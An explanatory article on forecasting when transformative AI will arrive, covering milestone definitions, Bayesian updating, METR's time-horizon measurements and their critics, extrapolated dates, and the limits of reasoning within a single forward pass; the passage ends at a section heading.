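# What AI capability evidence implies about when transformative AI will arrive

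## Milestones, probabilities and the training of language models

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified ability or have a specified effect on the world. Serious estimates of when AI will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Governments, investors and AI companies make plans that depend on which estimates are more accurate.

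For decades, forecasters had little to base their estimates on except the human brain. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, begins its history with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human brain and arrived at a median of 2050. By 2025, language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, could write working software, and the AI Futures Project concluded that the models' test results had become a better guide than the brain. Much of the argument about dates is now about what models can already do and how closely those abilities relate to transformative AI.

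### What people are forecasting

Whether AI counts as transformative depends on its effects. Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Some forecasters make this measurable by requiring a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

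Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a milestone defined by ability. It means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but there is no agreed threshold for "nearly all". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the term to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but has no clear edge once you are climbing through it. OpenAI's charter speaks of most economically valuable work. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a far stricter test: a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. At the loose end, Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature*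 which argued that the best models of the day already counted as AGI.

The AI Futures Project has mostly given up the word for this reason and forecasts narrower milestones, three of which recur in the debate. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this test while still employing engineers and benefiting considerably from their work, because the test compares losing them with losing the AI.

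The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It differs from the Automated Coder mainly in research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

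The last milestone is what forecasters call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under AI Futures Project's test, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States when placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

These differences alone can lead people with the same beliefs to predict different dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is forecasting when a capability first exists and the other when its effects appear in the economy. The gap can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. It can presumably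 also be short, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch and cloud software can be adopted without rebuilding factories.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the substance hardly differs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked one random group when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that framing explains much of the gap. The occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon,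 and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model and data to forecast the same milestone, Automated Coder, but in spring 2026 Lifland's median date was mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's was mid-2028.

### A timeline is a distribution

A forecaster's full belief about when a milestone will arrive is a probability for each year, plus some probability for "much later" and "never", so a single year summarizes it poorly. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have arrived. The mode is the most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%.

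For AI milestones these numbers differ because the distributions have a long right tail. The event cannot happen earlier than now, but various obstacles could delay it for decades. Ord uses the example of Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early dates. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He has since moved his forecast earlier. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

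Readers tend to mistake a single forecast year for a firm prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and they later had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the probability distribution instead. Reported this way, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

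The form of the question affects these forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which the probability would reach given levels, such as 50%, and the other half for the probability at fixed dates. On the tasks question, the midpoint was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey averages the two.

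The other is what a median is conditional on. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI by 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the 50% chance implied by a median by that 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is approximate because medians across a panel do not strictly multiply. Without the condition, the probability reaches 50% in the later 2050s.

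Published forecasts also tend to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and then argue for such a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues assume that investment and improvement continue, though at varying rates. When a forecaster states no condition, it is safest to assume this one applies. A government-imposed pause would delay the milestone without showing that the forecast was bad.

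### How evidence moves a timeline

Suppose a forecaster is weighing just two possibilities, a short timeline and a long one, and a new result comes in. The useful question is how much more probable that result was under one than under the other. Statisticians call the answer the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the timeline is short ÷ its probability if the timeline is long)

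A forecaster who gives the short timeline a 50% probability has odds of 1 to 1. If they see a result that was twice as probable under the short timeline as under the alternative, their odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. The same result moves someone who started at 10%, with odds of 1 to 9, to 2 to 9, or 18%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they still disagree. With a real timeline, the forecaster updates every year at once, multiplying each year's probability by the probability of the result if transformative AI arrives that year, then rescaling so that the total is one.

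An impressive result need not change a forecast if the forecaster already expected it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). He did not update on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, because he had expected it. He was surprised by how early useful AI agents had arrived and how fast AI companies' revenue was growing, and on balance he brought his AGI timeline forward by about a year. A listener who had expected the agents but not the growth in task length should have updated on the growth in task length instead of the agents.

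The absence of an expected result is also evidence. If the result had a 60% chance of appearing under the short timeline and 30% under the long one, its absence had a 40% chance under the short timeline and 70% under the long one. A forecaster who gave the short timeline a 50% chance should then drop to about 36%. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes a case of this kind in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but by August progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

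A forecaster can simply multiply the likelihood ratios of several results only if the results are independent. Two independent results, each with a ratio of two, would take the forecaster from 50% to 80%. But if a company has trained its models heavily on programming, their scores on three different programming tests will all rise for that reason, and a forecaster who multiplies the three ratios will have counted one fact three times.

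The arithmetic of Bayes' rule is easy, but the likelihood ratios are judgements, because nobody can measure how probable a given test score would be if AGI were thirty years away. Still, forecasters using the rule must at least state what they would have expected to see if they were wrong.

### How developers make and use a language model

Which results count as surprising depends partly on where a model's abilities come from. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of what actually came next. After many repetitions, the model has learned grammar,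 facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people reason, because all of these help it predict text. Its average prediction error on text it has not seen before is called the pretraining loss.

A later stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on outcomes. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that succeeded or made progress. This requires quick and reliable checks, which are available for programming and mathematics but not for running a company. For Wiblin, one of the main open questions in forecasting is how far the gains from checkable tasks carry over to the rest of human work. If they carry over strongly, more of the same training could bring models to human level at messy work too. If they hardly carry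 over, the result could be a model that is superb at programming but still mediocre at overseeing a research programme.

Models also use computation after training, whenever somebody uses them. A model can answer at once, or it can first write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and use that to reach an answer. Longer reasoning takes more computation. According to Wiblin, chains of thought have grown hundreds or thousands of times longer in a few years, mainly because people now set models much bigger tasks. He had worried that this would make AI more expensive than the people it might replace, but an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, persuaded him otherwise. It found that on one set of software tasks, a model's cost per success had stayed around 3% of the cost of paying a person.

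In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists these three as drivers of recent progress and adds a fourth, agent scaffolding. Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep working over many steps.

Forecasters need to know which of the four produced an improvement. A developer pays for better pretraining once and benefits in every later use, but it pays for longer reasoning each time the model is used. A much larger pretraining run may also produce a jump that does not repeat until the developer has the chips for an even larger one. A forecaster who mistakes that jump for a faster trend will predict dates that are too early.

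### From a test result to a date

Predicting the date of a milestone from what models can do requires three inferences: from test scores to real ability, from current ability to future ability, and from ability to the milestone itself. An otherwise good argument can fail at any of them.

Test scores can overstate what models can do, and they can also hide differences between models. Questions leak into the training data, and developers who compete on a test may improve the score faster than the underlying skill. Tests also favour tasks that someone can specify and mark. By mid-2026 the best models beat experienced professionals on well-defined tasks from 44 professions, while a model in charge of a real café in Stockholm was losing money and ordering eggs that the staff could not cook. Each test also covers only a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives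 the example of two early models, GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on very hard mathematics problems even though GPT-2 was much more capable. Two models with near-perfect scores may also differ a lot.

Forecasting future AI ability usually means extending a past trend. The extrapolation doesn't account for what has been driving the trend, a limitation the same paper acknowledges in its own forecasts. Progress could slow if growth in chips, money or researchers slows, or speed up if AI helps with AI research. AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a few years of data give some support for extrapolating a few more years, but very little for extrapolating thirty.

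The inference from ability to milestone gets less attention and may be the weakest of the three. Forecasts of the Automated Coder often rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters then have to decide how long a horizon is enough. Kokotajlo has wondered in print whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. Those answers differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which shifts the forecast date by almost three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months and by six years if it doubles every seven. In early 2026 he lowered his own requirement from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, though no measurement had settled the question. At the faster rate, that change alone brings the date forward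 by about six months.

Forecasting the later milestones requires more than a threshold. Writing code is only part of AI research, so an Automated Coder would not automatically lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even a company that replaced its whole staff with AI might not have enough chips to run its experiments. Wiblin thinks its rate of progress might only double, or might rise ten- or twentyfold, and says that nobody knows. Transformative AI comes later still, after other organisations have put the technology to use, and a programming test provides almost no information about how long that takes.

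## The length of tasks that models can complete

Most forecasts based on what models can already do rely on one measurement, the time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025 because ordinary test scores are hard to relate to real work. A forecaster who sees scores of 70% on one benchmark and 40% on another learns little about which jobs a model could take over. Hours of work are a more useful scale because people know roughly what an afternoon's programming involves, and because the same scale covers both a model that can only complete a line of code and one that can finish a week's project.

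### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, all scored automatically. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take from one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and come from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, which METR counts as eight hours each.

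METR then timed people on the tasks. Its staff timed themselves on the shortest ones, and outside professionals with about five years' experience on average did the rest, with the same instructions and tools as the models. For most tasks, the researchers discarded failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. In total, people made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timing and estimated the length themselves.

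Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, using a simple scaffold. Each attempt counted as either a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, success meant reaching roughly the human standard.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the model's results. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls off with length. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is about 1.39, which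 gives:

80% horizon = *h* × e^(−1.39/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. That fourfold gap implies a β of about 1, using natural logarithms. Because the curve is symmetrical, the model's predicted success rate is 20% on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, or just under four hours.

Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

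The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks close to its horizon. According to METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.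 Running a failed task again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, from the release of GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Growth looked faster from 2024 onwards, but the researchers had only six models from that period, so they could not rule out noise.

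In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task suite with one of 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though people had timed only five of the 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, the same as on the old suite once newer models were included. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. Most of that drop came from the new tasks. The two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on them and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper.

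Within months, the new suite had few tasks left that the latest models failed, and METR needs plenty of these to measure a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over 12. With few hard tasks left, the estimates also began to depend more on choices about the analysis. In a METR research note from March 2026, Alexander Barry described a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

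Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes many hours. Having three people complete each of thirty 27-hour tasks would take about 2,400 hours, nearly as long as all the human timing in the 2025 study.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The update also included open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

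The doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months cover different periods, so the drop from one to the next doesn't necessarily mean that progress is steadily accelerating. When METR looked only at models released since 2024, it had already found a doubling time of 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on its replacement. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is good evidence that the faster pace has lasted, but much weaker evidence that the pace is still increasing.

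A cruder check gives a slightly slower rate. Task length rose from 59 minutes in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.8 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months. The start and end figures come from different tasks, so the gap between 4.4 and 3.6 months may mean very little. Both rates are much faster than the original trend of one doubling every seven months, at which 59 minutes would have grown to only about eight hours.

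One forecast shows how hard it was to judge the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had estimated AI timelines using the human brain as a reference point, predicted the longest horizon METR would have measured by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after the previous leader, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra responded with *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original median. But METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so this doesn't settle whether she was right to revise her forecast.

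### Extrapolating from 27 hours

Turning a horizon into a date takes a target and a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as their target. A new employee often starts to contribute at around that point, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge of a workplace as a new employee does. A working year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by 27:

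log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6  and  log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months per doubling, 2.6 doublings take a little over nine months and 6.2 take about 22 months. The table's starting date is November 2026. The 80% rows are based on the assumption that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was in the 2025 study.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
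| One month at 50% success | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One year at 50% success | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| One month at 80% success | 5.0 | May 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| One year at 80% success | 8.5 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |

In the right-hand column, horizons grow much more slowly than they have for nearly three years. Even so, the column's date for a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate is earlier than Kwa and colleagues' 2025 forecast, which had an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

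The projected dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. If the true horizon in November was half what METR reported, every date in the table is later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate. If the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait is twice as long, and the one-year horizon moves from 2028 to 2030. Kwa and colleagues made the same comparison for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Halving that horizon delayed their projected date for a one-month horizon by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by almost five years.

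The time horizon at 80% reliability grows at the same rate as the horizon at 50%, but from a lower starting point. If it is a fifth of the 27-hour horizon at 50%, it is 5.4 hours, and reaching 27 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. The ratio between the two horizons varies between models. For GPT-5 it was about 5.5, based on METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

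The 80% figures are also less reliable than the 50% ones. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a new model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the error in the published 80% horizons at about a factor of ten. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the 80% dates by about a year.

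For some work, even an 80% success rate is far too low, but METR cannot measure the horizon at 99%. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 study's lead author, estimates that measuring it would require about 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no scoring mistakes.

Growth could also be faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything experts can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds one, the curve must at some point rise faster than any steady doubling. A simple model makes each doubling a fixed percentage shorter than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-month horizon then arrives in August 2027, only slightly earlier than with steady doubling, and the one-year horizon in spring 2028, about five months earlier. But the infinite series of doublings takes only 36 months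 in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. With a 5% reduction, it does so in November 2032.

We cannot tell from the data which of these curves is right. METR found that an exponential fitted the results for AI models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date. On the data from Time Horizon 1.1, though, the same reanalysis found that four reasonable models fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts. According to Kwa, changing only the setting for this acceleration in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The choice of curve mostly doesn't matter when extrapolating only two or three doublings, but over six or more it may affect the forecast as much as the measurements do.

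There are more concrete reasons to expect the pace to change. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on computing power would slow the trend somewhat, and that recent gains from training models to act over many steps might be a one-time boost. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have, and that this would speed up the trend.

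Longer targets are also vaguer. People who work on something for a year talk to colleagues and get corrections from a manager. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets that feedback or someone who works entirely alone, and concludes that the question has no right answer because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

### Are the tasks and human times good enough?

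Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the harshest published criticism of the method, argues that the measurements support no conclusions. It objects to the tasks, to their possible leakage into training data, and most of all to how METR timed people.

The tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score all of them, nothing changes while the model works, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as novelty, limited resources and the need for real-time coordination. No model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. For forecasting, it matters more whether progress is slower on messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign that it is. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both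 the messier and the less messy half.

The evidence for equal progress covers only a narrow range of messiness. The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the work that matters most for automating research.

The leaks are harder to assess. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR took 46 groups of tasks from this collection. Of the 35 that Witkin identified, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. A model that has memorized an answer will appear to have a longer horizon than it has. Leaks should affect the November figure less, because METR wrote new tasks for it.

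Witkin mainly criticizes how METR timed humans. METR recruited largely through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so the others could often make more by working slowly. Most participants also knew little about the particular problem they were given. When METR gave contractors five real issues from its own software, they took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

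METR accepts the last point and advises readers to think of the horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. On those five issues, models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the staff's times would predict. If the ratio between the contractors' and staff's times held generally, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. This is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of a senior engineer's time.

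Overstated human times are a weaker reason to distrust the dates. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves down but its slope stays the same. Even an 18-fold error would shift the dates by only 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at the current rate. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. Specialists might save a much larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case METR has overstated the length of long tasks the most, and growth has been slower than it appears.

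The accuracy of the human task times is crucial, and an error in them has already turned up once. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from public software projects, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, against 104 days for the same period on their own tasks. They traced the difference to the estimated human times for the bug fixes, which were too low for the easiest ones. Errors on the short tasks alone were apparently enough to shorten the doubling time by a third.

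Suppose METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks five times more than that of the short ones. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon on METR's second suite rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, which is 6.5 doublings. The true growth would then be 4.2 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 200 days instead of 131. The horizon would still be growing, but the forecast date for a distant target would move back by years.

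Some of the errors point in the opposite direction. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured times, as Witkin argues, but it inflates those for short tasks most, so correcting for it would make the growth steeper. METR also discarded failed attempts, which leaves out evidence of longer times, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that.

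Kwa addressed many of these criticisms in a note that METR published in January 2026. He conceded that the horizons are imprecise and wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. Taking an ordinary average of the human times instead of a geometric one would raise the horizons by about 25%. He also noted that developers can train models on any task that a program can score, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities. But he stood by the trend. The tasks ranged in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even timing errors that grew with task length should not change the doubling time much. His colleague Tom Cunningham was less sure about recent years, because people had timed so few of the long tasks. If METR's researchers systematically misjudged those tasks' lengths, they could have misjudged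 the acceleration in 2025.

Witkin had also complained that METR's confidence intervals treated the human times as exact, when Witkin expected the uncertainty in those times to be "enormous". *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the confidence intervals for the horizons became only 14% wider. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

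The reanalysis confirms that the individual horizon estimates are rough. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias because the data were lacking. If METR assigned its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the measured rate.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether human time tracks difficulty for models at all task lengths. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the models' successes and failures. Overall, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this easier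 range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years is less impressive than it looks. The rise since then, from one hour to 27 hours, was entirely above that range.

There may be other flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line, and every target in the table above is longer than that.

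### Horizons outside software

METR's main tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and security. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, with rougher data. It reported similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. For computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

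If an area like that improves at the same rate as software, it will reach any given horizon 5.3 to 6.6 doublings later than software does. That is a lag of up to two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and three to four years if it doubles every seven months. Transformative AI depends on many kinds of work, so a forecaster probably has to add a lag of this kind to any date based on the software trend.

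The rate may not be the same, however. The research group Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on several measures of AI ability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. If it hasn't, the seven-month column of the table may be a better guide to that work than the 3.6-month one, and the gap between software and everything else will widen.

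In some areas the method does not work, because longer tasks are not reliably harder for a model. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with the models' success. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks. When success hardly depends on length, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and a small change in a model's average score can move the point where the curve crosses 50% from minutes to days.

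The horizon on real work seems to be much shorter, even in the companies that build the models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has observed in its internal use, and 41 times as long as Google's.

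## Hard problems solved without written reasoning

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks, and METR doesn't limit how much reasoning models write out. When it had to answer at once, without writing anything down, it could only solve mathematics problems that take a person about three and a half minutes. Forecasters call this no-CoT (no chain of thought) performance. It interests them because METR's figure combines two kinds of progress, getting more done in each step and taking more steps, which may not continue at the same pace.

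### What fits in one pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token by running a separate calculation called a forward pass. The text goes through a series of layers, each layer works on the results of the one before, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

A single layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The developer fixes the number of layers before training starts; GPT-3 had 96. Suppose someone asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to find the age before it can look up the element, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. If a problem requires more dependent steps than the layers can fit, the model can't work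 through it in one pass.

Writing removes that limit. Once the model has written "86", the number is part of the text, and the next pass runs it through every layer from the bottom of the stack. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses a measure that researchers at Google DeepMind defined, the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. For an ordinary model, this path is about as long as the stack is tall. By writing a thousand tokens, the model can link a thousand such paths together.

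Computer scientists have proved versions of this. Nearly all language models are transformers. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a simple type of fixed-depth circuit can do anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do. Such circuits are good at work that splits into independent parts, like adding up a long list of numbers. If a standard conjecture is right, they can't keep track of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

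In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal let the transformer write intermediate steps before answering. The transformer can follow the cups if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the problem. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 and trained small transformers on shuffling problems. The transformers were much more accurate when they could write out their steps.

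These theorems are about problems that grow without limit, so they can't be used to work out how many steps a real model with a hundred or so layers can take. They also describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, which training may not find. We need experiments to measure how many steps real models can take.

### Three and a half minutes of mathematics

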